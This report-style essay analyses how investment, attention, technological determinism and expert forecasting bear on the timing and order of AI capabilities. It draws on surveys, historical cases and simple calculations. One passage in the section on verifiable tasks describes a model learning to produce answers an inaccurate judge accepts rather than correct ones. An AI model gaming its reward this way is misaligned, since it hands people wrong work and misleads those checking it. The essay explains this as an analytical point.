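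ln(2) / ln(3.75) ≈ 0.5 years

sooner. If investment would have stayed flat, so that only the chips improved, the gain would be 1.7 years.

But another chatbot would probably have attracted similar attention before long. Google had demonstrated one called LaMDA in 2021 without opening it to the general public. If a rival had released a popular chatbot a year after ChatGPT, and the same spending had followed, later capabilities would have arrived at most a year later than they did. A reasonable guess is therefore that ChatGPT brought them forward by six months to a year, although nobody can observe how much companies would have spent without it.

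### DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a free model that performed about as well as the best American ones. Singer and Sheehan report that state-owned companies and local governments in China rushed to use it. But venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups was almost 50% lower in the first quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, as investors worried about slow growth, regulation and relations with the United States.

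Even the official enthusiasm partly predated R1. China announced its "AI+" initiative, a campaign to use AI throughout the economy, in 2024. Most of the new projects also applied existing models in places such as hospitals and hotels, which would do little to make new capabilities arrive sooner.

After R1 made DeepSeek famous, provincial officials reportedly began to screen its potential investors and told recruiters to leave its staff alone, and some employees had to hand in their passports. These restrictions may have helped the company by keeping its team together, but they also made it harder to raise money and work with people abroad. A shortage of advanced chips may also have delayed its next model. American export controls contributed to that shortage. R1 did not cause the controls, which dated from 2022, though it may have given American officials a reason to tighten them.

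In the United States, investors feared that cheaper models would need fewer chips, and on 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value. Attention had moved share prices within days, but companies hardly changed their budgets, and there was no visible effect on construction. OpenAI and its partners had announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres, the day after R1 came out, so they must have prepared it earlier. The largest technology companies spent roughly $440 billion on capital investment that year.

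### When attention causes delay

In July 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron to lead to machines that could walk, talk, reproduce themselves and be conscious. At the demonstration, a program learned to tell left from right in about fifty attempts. The Navy kept funding the work for years, so there was no sudden backlash, but such large claims were easy for critics of neural networks to attack.

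Exaggeration can leave a field worse off than if nobody had noticed it. Suppose that publicity doubles a field's budget for three years, and that disappointed funders then halve it for seven. Over the decade, the field gets

3 × 2 + 7 × 0.5 = 9.5

years' worth of its normal budget instead of ten. The loss in progress is probably larger, because hurried projects duplicate one another during the boom and trained people leave during the cut. On the other hand, money that comes early can produce a result that prevents the cut. Whether a boom helps depends on whether the capability is close enough to arrive before funders lose patience.

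Lipton and Steinhardt suspect that press and investor interest encourages exaggerated descriptions of programs, such as calling a fairly simple neural network a "simulated brain". They argue that describing programs in human terms provides material for popular coverage, but admit that it is hard to tell whether such language attracted investors or resulted from their interest.

Heavy coverage may also make a company less willing to change a method that isn't working. Gies College of Business (2025) describes a study of start-ups in which more media attention was associated with more changes of strategy up to a point, and with fewer beyond it. Companies with venture capital were especially sensitive to coverage. Similarly, the builders of DARPA's self-driving vehicle in the 1980s had to prepare for public demonstrations instead of fixing its general weaknesses.

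### The alarm of 2026

Public alarm about AI grew from July 2026, and calls for a slowdown followed. So far there is little sign that either has reduced spending. The largest technology companies plan to spend as much as $828 billion in 2026, well above the just over $600 billion forecast at the end of 2025 for a slightly different group. Microsoft made a small cut because suppliers were late.

American venture investment in AI fell from an average of $178 billion a quarter in the first half of the year to about $71 billion in the third quarter. But a few very large rounds had inflated the earlier figures, and $71 billion is still about a third more than the average quarter of 2025. The alarm could explain the timing of the drop, but the end of those rounds would explain it at least as well.

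Coefficient Giving is expected to give $1 billion to AI safety work in 2026, two and a half times what it gave in 2025 but only about 0.1% of what the technology companies plan to invest. The public also has few direct ways to influence the people who decide on that investment. Very large deals make up about 73% of the world's AI investment, according to a figure cited in *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?*

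Alarm can even encourage spending. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that belief in AI's power to transform society creates pressure to build it first, and people who warn about very powerful AI usually share that belief. Governments already thought this way before 2026. The opening lines of China's 2017 plan, in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), list building a "first-mover advantage" among its aims.

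Fear of losing jobs might instead slow the use of capabilities that already exist. Sheehan's *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* describes protests by taxi drivers in Wuhan against Baidu's driverless taxis, and rumours that China's planning agency was increasingly worried about unemployment. A government that limited driverless taxis in response would delay new capabilities only if companies then expected to earn less from them and cut their research.

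It may also be too early to see an effect, because companies commit to building data centres years before opening them. In June 2026, just before the alarm, South Korea announced an investment plan of about $880 billion, including a second cluster of chip factories, according to The Next Web (2026). If the alarm reduces spending, the first sign will probably be fewer orders for data centres due to open in 2028 or 2029.

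## Is the order of AI advances fixed by technology?

Money and public attention can change which capabilities come first only if technology leaves the order open. Barnett and colleagues think that it leaves very little open. Their argument covers technology in general and runs roughly as follows:

1. Each technology depends on earlier ones. Nobody could have invented the telescope before people learned to grind lenses.
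2. Inventions appear soon after their prerequisites exist, often in several places at once.
3. Societies with no contact arrived at the same basic technologies, which suggests that a problem often has only one efficient solution.
4. Nobody can hold back for long a technology that gives its users a quick, overwhelming advantage.

Barnett and colleagues conclude that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever anyone chooses, a view called technological determinism. The dates can still change, because they accept that bans and other barriers cause delays. If a ban can delay a technology, a lack of money presumably can too.

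### Counting multiple discoveries

Most of the evidence for the second premise comes from cases where several people made the same discovery independently. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 such cases. They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, although nobody can know beforehand what it will be.

In 1961, the sociologist Robert Merton argued that discoveries made only once are the ones that need a special explanation (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). Scientists often drop a project when somebody else publishes first, so many second discoveries are never recorded. Merton (1963) added that, for a century and a half, people of every school had been pointing out cases in which several people made the same discovery independently.

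The psychologist Dean Simonton later merged several such lists into one of 1,546 cases, according to Kevin Kelly's book *What Technology Wants* (2010). Simonton counted how many discoveries had two independent discoverers, how many had three, and so on. The counts resembled a Poisson distribution, the pattern that appears when many people each have a small, independent chance of finding something. If ideas have μ discoverers on average, the share with exactly k discoverers is

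e^(−μ) · μ^k / k!

Kelly takes this to mean that individual inventors are replaceable, because if one misses an idea another will find it. But the formula also gives a share for k = 0, the ideas that nobody found. Merton's list of 264 cases allows a rough estimate. It has 179 discoveries with two discoverers and 51 with three. In a Poisson distribution the ratio of threes to twos is μ/3, so μ is 3 × 51/179, or about 0.85. The rest of the distribution follows:

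| Independent discoverers | Predicted number of ideas | Merton's list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 490 | Cannot appear |
| One | 419 | Left out |
| Two | 179 | 179 |
| Three | 51 | 51 |
| Four | 11 | 17 |
| Five | 2 | 6 |
| Six or more | Fewer than 1 | 11 |

So the model often cited as evidence of inevitability implies that nobody made 43% of the possible discoveries. That figure is very uncertain, because it extrapolates from ideas that people had to ideas that nobody had, and the model predicts too few ideas with many discoverers. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, found the same excess of such ideas in four datasets, including Merton's and Simonton's. They still consider breakthroughs inevitable, and think funding affects how and when breakthroughs happen. But the excess suggests that researchers concentrate on some ideas and neglect others, in which case the share that nobody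 finds is probably larger than 43%.

The model also shows how funding could matter, because the average μ depends on how many people are looking. Twice as many researchers, spread evenly across topics, would raise μ to 1.7 and cut the undiscovered share to 18%. If the new researchers all joined the most popular topics, the undiscovered share would hardly change.

### Would somebody else have done it?

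A list of multiple discoveries cannot show how common they are, but Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that tried to measure this. In a 1966 survey of nearly 2,000 scientists, 63% said that somebody had beaten them to a result at least once. Only 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project, which suggests a risk of about 2.5% over a whole project. The two answers are compatible, since a scientist who carries out 40 projects at that risk has a 64% chance of being beaten at least once. In more recent data on protein structures, the risk is 2.9%. Formal disputes over who invented something first affected only about 0.02% of successful American patent applications.

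If an idea's discoverer had given up, and somebody else had a 2–3% chance of publishing it each year, the chance that nobody would have published it after 20 years would be 54–67% (0.97^20 to 0.98^20). Clancy warns that this calculation treats all ideas alike, although important ones attract more rivals. For example, many people are working on better chatbots, while a program that reads parish registers may have one team or none.

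Wars provide another test, because they stop scientists from reading each other's work. During the First World War, citations to papers from the other side fell by 85%, and the two sides' research topics became less similar each year. After the Cold War, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis got help with a problem he had been unable to solve for 20 years, because Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

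By contrast, Kelly describes how six teams in four countries separately derived a formula during the Second World War that was needed to calculate how much material a nuclear chain reaction requires. But all six had started from the published discovery of nuclear fission and had the same goal. Whether isolated researchers converge seems to depend on whether they share a goal, and funders have a good deal of influence over goals.

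### What separate societies have in common

The third premise has some striking numbers behind it. The archaeologist John Troeng listed 53 prehistoric inventions that arose separately in Africa, in western Eurasia, and in east Asia and Australia. Kelly and a statistician compared the order in which they appeared. The correlation was 0.93 for those three regions and 0.85 when they added the Americas, where 22 of the inventions also appeared. A value of 1 means an identical order. (Kelly puts the level expected by chance at 0.5, but for an ordinary correlation it is 0.)

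A correlation of 0.93 leaves more freedom than it suggests. Imagine 52 inventions that fall into four eras of 13. Every society goes through the eras in the same order, but within each era the inventions come in random order. The average rank correlation between two such societies is

1 − (13² − 1) / (52² − 1) ≈ 0.94

So Kelly's result is about what we would expect if technology fixed only the order of the eras, and everything in AI since 2012 might belong to a single era. Troeng's list also leaves out every invention that arose in only one or two regions, yet the Americas still had fewer than half of the 53 inventions on it.

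People in the Americas also hardly used the wheel before the Spanish arrived, although Barnett and colleagues name it as a case of convergence. Archaeologists have found wheeled toys there from that period, but no carts or potter's wheels. *Progression of the Inevitable*, an earlier version of Kelly's chapter, dates the wheel to about 3000 BC in the Old World. Some historians blame the lack of animals to pull carts, but Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Barnett and colleagues, points out that people could have pushed wheelbarrows, and that the Maya built a paved road more than 60 miles long. Even if every society would have adopted the wheel eventually, a gap of more than 4,000 years shows that convergence is very little help in predicting when a technology will arrive.

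### Inventions that came late

The Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* proposes two conditions that an invention must meet before its absence needs explaining. It must be technically possible, and there must be a market for it. Many famous late inventions fail one of these:

| Invention | Sign of delay | How convincing it is |
|---|---|---|
| Dandy horse, a bicycle without pedals | People could have built one in antiquity | Weak: it was impractical, and useful bicycles needed 19th-century manufacturing |
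| Lift safety brake | The mechanism could have existed much earlier | Weak: few people needed it before lifts had engines |
| General anaesthetic | Suitable drugs existed long before | Mixed: testing doses was so dangerous that one pioneer crippled his mother and blinded his wife |
| Wheeled transport in the Americas | Toys already had wheels | Fairly good, though carts would have been less useful without animals |
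| Safety pin | It is only bent wire | Good |
| Randomised clinical trials | They need no special equipment | Good |

The last example comes from Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026), and most of the others from a study by Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology. Potter asked the AI model Claude when each of a long list of inventions first became possible, and *(Roughly) Daily* reproduces the results. Of 166 inventions, 90% appeared within 50 years of when inventing them would have been straightforward. About 18% came more than a century after they first became plausible. Recent inventions had shorter delays. Of the 60 made after 1900, three quarters appeared within ten years of the straightforward date and all within 50. Electronics had the shortest delays of any field.

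These results favour the determinists, but the dates are an AI model's estimates, which Potter thinks are mostly good. The list also stops around 1970, so it leaves out anything that was possible in 1930 but still missing in 1970.

Whether AI advances arrive soon after they become possible depends on what counts as "soon". Statistical translation and AlexNet each came about ten years after they were feasible, which would count as fairly prompt in Potter's study. But ten years is longer than the time between AlexNet and the first language models that could write a passable essay. One can therefore believe both that inventions appear soon after they become possible and that AI capabilities have been delayed a decade by a lack of money or ideas.

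### How many orders the prerequisites allow

The first premise is plainly true, but it fixes only part of the order. A simplified family tree of recent AI, in which each item needs the one it is indented under, might look like this:

- Deep learning on graphics chips
  - Accurate speech recognition
  - Accurate image recognition
    - Go at champion level
  - Large language model
    - Chatbot
    - Reasoning model, trained to work through problems step by step

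Seven items can come in 7!, or 5,040, different orders. The tree rules out most of them. In a random order, deep learning comes first of the seven one time in seven. Image recognition comes before Go half the time, and the language model comes before both of its descendants a third of the time. The number of orders that obey all three rules is

5,040 × 1/7 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 120

Cost further limits the possible orders. A large language model takes far more compute than a good speech or image recogniser, so it would almost certainly have come after both. Adding that rule leaves 18 orders, though costs also depend partly on earlier choices, as Hooker's argument about hardware suggests. The 18 orders differ in whether speech or image recognition came first, whether chatbots or reasoning models came first, and when a system mastered Go. Google DeepMind could have put off Go for years without delaying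 any other advance in the tree.

The answer also depends on how broadly we describe an invention. Kelly thinks that the electric light bulb was inevitable, since historians have found 23 people who invented one before Edison, but that its details depended on chance, culture and who was paying. The same is true of the transistor, which two German physicists at a Westinghouse laboratory in Paris invented independently two months after Bell Labs. Westinghouse saw no market for it in France and closed the laboratory, while the Americans invested heavily, so money affected who developed transistors but not whether the world got them.

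### Were reasoning models discovered independently?

Reasoning models look like a recent case of multiple discovery. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that wrote out a long chain of reasoning before it answered. OpenAI had trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for good results instead of giving it examples to copy. DeepSeek showed a similar model in November, and Google released one in December. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 and another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi k1.5. Both companies reported that rewarding correct final answers worked well without the elaborate search methods many researchers had expected to need.

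DeepSeek and Moonshot probably did find that simple recipe separately. But neither was independent of OpenAI, which had already announced that reinforcement learning worked and that results improved when the model had longer to think. OpenAI kept the details secret, but its rivals no longer had to wonder whether the approach was worth the money.

In February 2024, seven months before o1, DeepSeek had already published work on using reinforcement learning to improve a language model's mathematics. Without OpenAI's example, it might have reached something like R1 six months to a year later than it did, though that is a guess. A delay of decades is hard to believe, because several rich laboratories had strong language models and mathematics problems whose answers software could check.

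The variational autoencoder, a network that learns to generate new examples such as pictures, is a clearer case of independent discovery. Diederik Kingma and Max Welling in Amsterdam published it in December 2013, and a team at DeepMind published essentially the same method a few weeks later, too soon to have copied it.

Several people discovered backpropagation independently, but only years after its ingredients were available. Multiple independent discoveries therefore do not show that an idea arrived as early as it could have.

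### When competition decides

Technological determinism may be true of only some technologies. In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe argues that people who study single projects over a few years will see a lot of choice, while those who study whole societies over centuries will see much less. Economic and military competition limits choice over the long run. If a technology makes its users richer or stronger, they conquer or outcompete the others, or the others copy them to survive. In the end nearly everybody uses it, whatever they originally wanted.

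This requires rivals, a large advantage and enough time for the losers to fall behind. Barnett and colleagues use similar conditions to explain why countries limited nuclear power, which has substitutes, but kept nuclear weapons. They treat human cloning as a real exception, though a weak one, because it has been feasible for only about a generation and would take decades to give anyone an advantage.

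Drago objects that this makes the theory impossible to refute. If a technology is possible and nobody develops it, a determinist can always say that it did not offer a decisive advantage. The objection is fair, but someone could meet it by judging a technology's advantage first, then checking how long it took to develop. Machine translation would count against the determinists. Governments in America, Europe and Japan wanted it and funded it at one time or another, yet the statistical method was still delayed by about ten years.

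Competition can select only among technologies that somebody has already built, so it does much more to explain why a technology spreads than when it first appears. Investors who expect a large advantage may pay for more attempts, but they still have to choose which ideas to fund.

A more cautious version of determinism is easier to defend. Fisher and Severini distinguish people who think AI will inevitably transform society from those, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who think it probably will if current trends continue and the technology proves feasible. They also argue that much of the disagreement among experts comes from different views of history, which technical knowledge of AI cannot settle.

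### Building the protection first

If technology only partly fixes the order of AI advances, funders could try to develop protective technologies before the dangerous ones they guard against. Drago, who credits the idea to Bostrom among others, calls this differential technological development. One example is solar power, which governments subsidised before it could compete with coal. Manufacturers learned to make panels more cheaply as they made more of them, until solar power could compete. Another example is the Apollo programme, which needed technology that ordinary customers would not have paid for in the 1960s.

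Drago also counts modern AI as an example, and thinks general AI is decades closer because Google chose to publish the Transformer, donors chose to fund OpenAI as a nonprofit, and OpenAI chose to release ChatGPT. That estimate is probably far too high, at least for ChatGPT, which seems to have brought later capabilities forward by a year at most. Both sides also have a commercial interest in the debate. Barnett and colleagues run a company that aims to automate all jobs, and their essay ends with a job advertisement. Drago's company builds AI meant to keep people in work.

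The earlier formula for a whole field gives an idea of what is possible. Suppose that a program able to attack power stations will arrive in 2030, and a good defence in 2032. If research on the defence is growing 40% a year, a budget three times as large throughout would bring it forward by

ln(3) / ln(1.4) ≈ 3.3 years

to late 2028. Tripling the budget of a small field costs little compared with what AI companies spend, so changing the order could be much cheaper than slowing everything down. It works only if the two technologies are on separate branches, though. A program that finds security holes helps attackers and defenders alike, and extra money for it would bring both forward.

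Determinists are probably right that the attack would still arrive in 2030, and that the world would have both technologies by 2040 whichever came first. But this matters less than it seems to, because the defence would now arrive a little over a year before the attack instead of two years after it. That is plenty of time to install a software update, but much too little to replace the control equipment in every power station.

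## Has anyone managed to predict the order of AI advances?

If earlier technologies largely determine the order in which AI capabilities arrive, experts should be able to predict that order. Groups of experts have tried several times since 1964. They repeatedly predicted household robots too early, and since 2016 they have predicted much too late a date for AI that can do research mathematics.

### The RAND study of 1964

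Gordon and Helmer collected forecasts from 82 experts for RAND, a research institute that advised the American military, and published them in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964). The experts, about half of them RAND staff or consultants, answered four rounds of questionnaires separately. Between rounds, they saw a summary of the group's answers and some of the reasons for them. This procedure, the Delphi technique, is meant to stop a forceful or famous participant from swaying the others.

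A panel on automation estimated the date by which each of 25 developments would have an even chance of having happened. Some dates below are ranges because Gordon and Helmer gave no exact date for those items and only listed them in order between items that had one.

| Development | Panel's median date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Machine translation with correct grammar | 1974–1979 | Mid-2010s |
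| Widespread robot servants and refuse collectors | 1979–1990 | Still not widespread |
| A machine that scores above 150 on an IQ test | 1990 | Probably the mid-2020s |
| Automated highways and self-driving cars | 1990–2010 | Driverless taxis from 2020, on ordinary roads |

Every date the panel predicted was too early. It correctly placed translation first among the four developments in the table, but it should have placed the robots last. The panel did better on office work. It put direct links between shops and banks near the top of its list, and those arrived long before any of the four.

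The experts also disagreed too much to give a precise order. Gordon and Helmer found that the middle half of the estimates usually covered a period about as long as the wait itself. For something expected in 30 years, that range would typically run from 20 to 50 years. The wording of a question also affected the estimates. The median date for the IQ machine moved from 1995 to 1990 after Gordon and Helmer specified that the machine only had to answer printed questions.

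### What AI researchers expected in 2016

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, asked 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences when each of 32 milestones would become feasible. In this series of surveys, a task is feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. Respondents were told to ignore whether any laboratory would.

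That is close to this report's definition of feasibility, and it makes the forecasts hard to check, because an arrival date shows only that the task was feasible by then.

The table compares eight of the forecasts with roughly when programs reached the milestones. All waits are in years from mid-2016.

| Milestone | Expected wait | Actual wait | First system to do it, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 3.6 | 3 | Pluribus, 2019 |
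| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant | 5.6 | More than 10 | None clearly |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place | 7.8 | 6 | Whisper, 2022 |
| Write simple Python programs from a description and examples | 8.2 | 5 | Codex, 2021 |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 8.8 | 4 | Agent57, 2020 |
| Write a history essay that gets high marks at school | 9.6 | 7 | GPT-4, 2023 |
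| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 33.8 | 9 | DeepSeekMath-V2, 2025 |
| Prove theorems that top journals would publish | 43.4 | 10 | An unreleased OpenAI model, 2026 |

The last date is the most debatable. In October 2026 OpenAI posted manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). But the milestone also required the program to think of the theorems itself, whereas here OpenAI supplied the problems.

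A rank correlation, like the one for prehistoric inventions, shows how well the expected order matches the real one. It is negative if the orders tend to be reversed. If d is the difference between a milestone's two ranks and n is the number of milestones, the correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Without the laundry, seven milestones remain. Speech and Atari each differ by two places and the other five match exactly, so the sum of d² is 8 and the correlation is 0.86. With the laundry in last place, the sum rises to 50 and the correlation falls to 0.40. If we keep the laundry but leave out poker and the two mathematics milestones, which were at the ends of the list, the correlation for the remaining five is −0.40.

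The same survey can look excellent or worse than useless, depending on which milestones we pick. The researchers could tell that poker would come long before research mathematics, but they were much less successful at ordering tasks they expected within a few years of one another. Even where they got the order right, their dates could be far off. The two mathematics milestones came about 24 and 33 years earlier than they predicted.

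*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (Levermore, 2023) evaluates the survey's dates instead of its order. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. The surveyed researchers scored 0.19. Levermore later reconsidered two milestones, including beating the best players of the video game StarCraft, and corrected the score to 0.21, only slightly better than always answering 50%. But the corrected score would have been worse if the researchers had expected everything 1.5 times later (0.26) or 1.5 times sooner (0.29).

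### The later surveys

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey in which respondents estimated when somebody would achieve a milestone and make it public, rather than when it would become feasible. A public achievement is easier to check than feasibility, but its date depends on decisions about funding and secrecy as well as technical difficulty.

AI Impacts, a research group that worked on the 2016 survey, repeated it in 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 results, from 2,778 respondents. Of the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, 21 had earlier forecast dates in 2023 and 11 had later ones. The average forecast moved one year earlier, about what we would expect after a year of large advances such as ChatGPT and GPT-4.

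These six of the 39 tasks in the 2023 survey had the longest expected waits:

| Task | Expected wait from 2023 |
|---|---|
| Work out the physical laws of a virtual world | 12 years |
| Replicate a high-quality machine learning paper | 12 years |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 17 years |
| Research and write a high-quality machine learning paper | 19 years |
| Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 22 years |
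| Solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 27 years |

In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems. Researchers had ranked this task last, but it took only about three years. Electricians still wire new homes. Carnegie Endowment (2025) had already noted that AI was matching people on many new tests much faster than expected, including tests of difficult mathematics and science.

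How a question is asked can change the expected dates by decades. In the 2023 survey, respondents who gave a year for a fixed probability expected machines to outperform people at every task in 17 years, while those who gave a probability for a fixed year expected it in 34. The expected date was 2047 when the question was about every task and 2116 when it was about every occupation. A ranking of tasks is less affected, because the average for each task combines the fixed-probability and fixed-year answers.

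The respondents also estimated how much slower AI would have progressed over the previous decade with half as much of various inputs. They thought halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress the most, and halving researchers' effort or progress in algorithms the least. They thought funding mattered substantially too. But opinions varied widely, and so many people answered 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspect some misunderstood the question.

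Forecasts over a single year seem to do better. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, survey respondents were about right on test scores for 2025, but underestimated revenue growth and overestimated public attention to AI. Many of them may share a particular outlook, since Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the survey as a way to track the belief that AI will soon automate its own research. Predicting next year's score on an existing test is also much easier than predicting the order in which new capabilities will arrive.

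### Moravec's paradox

We could also look for a general rule instead of asking experts about each task. The best-known rule comes from the robotics researcher Hans Moravec, who observed in the 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers could easily match adults at draughts or intelligence tests, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. Used as a forecast, this observation, called Moravec's paradox, implies that AI will master what people find hard before what they find easy.

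Moravec's explanation was evolution. Animals' senses and movements have been evolving for about a billion years, so people perceive and move well without noticing the effort. Abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. On this view, it seems especially difficult only because people are still bad at it.

Moravec's paradox would have predicted the order in which AI would learn to do mathematics and laundry better than the researchers did in 2016. It does less well on perception. Programs recognised photographs and transcribed speech years before they could do research mathematics, although seeing and hearing are among the oldest skills to evolve.

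Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, gives a more careful version of the argument. The brain has about 100 trillion connections. Storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, about 250,000 times Erdil's estimate of the information in the human genome. The genome is therefore too small to specify each connection, so evolution can only have shaped the brain's general layout and the way it learns, and each person has to learn the rest.

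Erdil estimates that the brain does the equivalent of 10^14 to 10^16 operations a second. Over the billion seconds or so before the age of 30, that comes to

10^23 to 10^25 operations

which is no more than half of the usual estimate for GPT-4's training run. Leading AI systems also learn from far more data than a person does. So where people still do better, the brain must have a better way of learning. Evolution had time to find one only for skills that are old, and reason to find one only for skills that helped people survive and have children. Communication is old, but being good at it is of little use to an animal whose companions are bad at it, so evolution did not improve it much.

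People differ little in skills that evolution has heavily optimized. Nearly everyone can walk across a room, but some mathematicians may be ten times as productive as others. Erdil therefore expects AI to take over a task earlier if the best people are much better at it than the typical person with the same training. Automation should also come earlier for tasks with plenty of training data.

Erdil's early group contains the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, writing novels, composing music, and parts of senior management. The late group contains car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons. Teachers and pharmacists work in person but don't need unusual dexterity, so Erdil doesn't put them in the late group.

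Two years later, mathematics and software fit the rule well. But Erdil wrote in December 2024, three months after OpenAI's o1 showed that rewarding correct answers improved a model's mathematics, so both were easier to foresee than they would have been in 2016. Erdil also calls the picture speculative.

The rule is mainly about feasibility, since human evolution does not depend on who funds AI. But funding can still affect the order by supplying missing data, which Erdil suggests paying people to produce or generating with AI. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) goes further and argues that AI can learn any task if enough people are paid to be recorded doing it. If so, funders could choose almost any order. The post gives no evidence that this works for physical tasks, and a video of somebody folding a shirt doesn't record how hard they pull on the cloth.

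### Does the paradox only reflect what researchers study?

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, rejects the paradox altogether. In January 2026, in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Narayanan pointed out that nobody had ever tested it. A test would need a fair sample of tasks, with a measure of how hard each one is for people and for AI. Researchers instead think of the tasks that interest them, which come from only two of the four possible groups:

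| | Easy for people | Hard for people |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for AI | Measuring how bright a picture is: too dull to discuss | Searching the web: useful, so companies keep improving it |
| Hard for AI | Playing football: a good challenge, because people show that it is possible | Predicting hit songs or share prices: too little progress to attract serious work |

An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose there are 400 tasks, 100 in each group, so that difficulty for people and difficulty for AI are unrelated. Researchers study every task in the two interesting groups and only ten in each of the others. Among the 220 tasks they study, the correlation is

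(20 − 200) / 220 ≈ −0.82

People who looked only at the tasks AI researchers work on would see a strong version of Moravec's paradox that did not exist in the full set of tasks. Narayanan concludes that the paradox describes what the AI community finds worth working on, and cannot be used to predict what will be easy or hard for AI.

Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. Reasoning may be a recent skill, but it builds on everything that animal brains learned earlier, and may not exist as a separate ability. Moravec's examples of good machine reasoning included STRIPS, a program from the 1970s that could plan how to stack blocks. Such programs worked only in small worlds with complete rules. Reasoning about ordinary life needs common sense, which is hard for machines according to the paradox.

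This is a good objection to treating the paradox as a law, because the choice of tasks affects which ones people compare. But it doesn't explain why computers learned to recognise a shirt long before they could fold one well. Household robots are in one of the groups that researchers do study, and investors have spent heavily on them. Image recognition was in the same group until deep learning largely solved it after 2012.

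The table also leaves out a lot of work on tasks that are hard for both people and AI. For example, many researchers worked on unsolved mathematics problems.

Narayanan's separate explanation for the limits of AI reasoning is more useful for predicting an order. A chess program can play millions of games and get each result at once, but nobody can tell a program immediately and accurately which of a million legal arguments are good. In medicine, AI is limited by what people know about the body. Narayanan therefore called superhuman reasoning a myth, and thought AI was still far from reasoning well enough to replace experts in law or scientific research.

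For mathematics, the results of late 2026 have made that view out of date, because they involve open problems from many fields, not a small world like chess. In theoretical physics, Chandra and colleagues report in *TheoPhysEval* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra gave the right final answer to 49 of 50 unpublished research calculations. However, these problems were well defined, so the results are compatible with Narayanan's point about feedback. They also do not settle how good AI is at legal argument or at choosing what to research.

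Narayanan also warns that the paradox gives people false comfort about robots. If they assume robotics will always be difficult, they may be unprepared for a sudden advance like the one in image recognition.

### Do tasks that computers can check come first?

Narayanan's point about feedback suggests a rival rule, that AI masters verifiable tasks first. These are tasks whose results can be checked automatically and with little effort, such as writing a proof or a program with tests.

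The reason is that reinforcement learning needs a score for each of a model's many attempts at a problem. Suppose that a model solves a certain kind of problem 2% of the time. In 64 attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.98^64 ≈ 73%

so even a weak model gets something to learn from on most problems. If software checks each attempt for one cent, 64 attempts at each of 100,000 problems cost $64,000 to check. If a lawyer charges $100 to judge each attempt, the bill is $640 million.

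A judge's accuracy matters as much as cost. If a judge accepts every right answer but also 5% of wrong ones, and only 20 of 1,000 attempts are right, it accepts those 20 and 49 of the 980 wrong ones. About 70% of the rewards then go to wrong answers, so training teaches the model to produce answers the judge accepts, whether or not they are right.

Several cases fit the rule. Poker and Atari games, which keep score automatically, were the first two milestones reached in the table for 2016. Code and mathematics improved very quickly once labs began using reinforcement learning on language models. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents'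 papers. These results are early, and the team plans to repeat the tests with newer models.

Other cases do not fit the idea that AI masters easily checked tasks first. GPT-4 could write a good school essay two years before any model matched the best Putnam students, even though no program can reliably mark an essay, while anyone with the answers can mark much of a mathematics contest. Language models learned to write mainly by imitating text, which requires examples but no checker. Computers could also check formal proofs decades before AI was any good at finding them.

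The "NP-complete" problems that Narayanan mentions are an even clearer exception. One example is finding a route through a set of cities that is shorter than a given length. Checking a proposed route is quick, but computer scientists have strong reasons to think that no method can quickly find a short enough route in every case.

The rule works better if it also requires that the model already succeeds at the task some of the time. A model that always fails learns nothing from having its answers checked, however easy they are to check. Language models had to learn enough mathematics by imitation to solve some problems before trial and error could improve them quickly. This would explain why models did not become good at all verifiable tasks at once, and why they became good at writing essays before mathematics.

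Robots are a harder test. A camera can probably check whether a shirt is folded, but each attempt takes time. At two minutes each, the 6.4 million attempts in the example above would take one robot 24 years, or 240 robots about five weeks. A rich company could afford 240 robots, so slow trials do not fully explain the delay. The calculation assumes that the robot already succeeds 2% of the time and that there is a way to crumple the shirts again.

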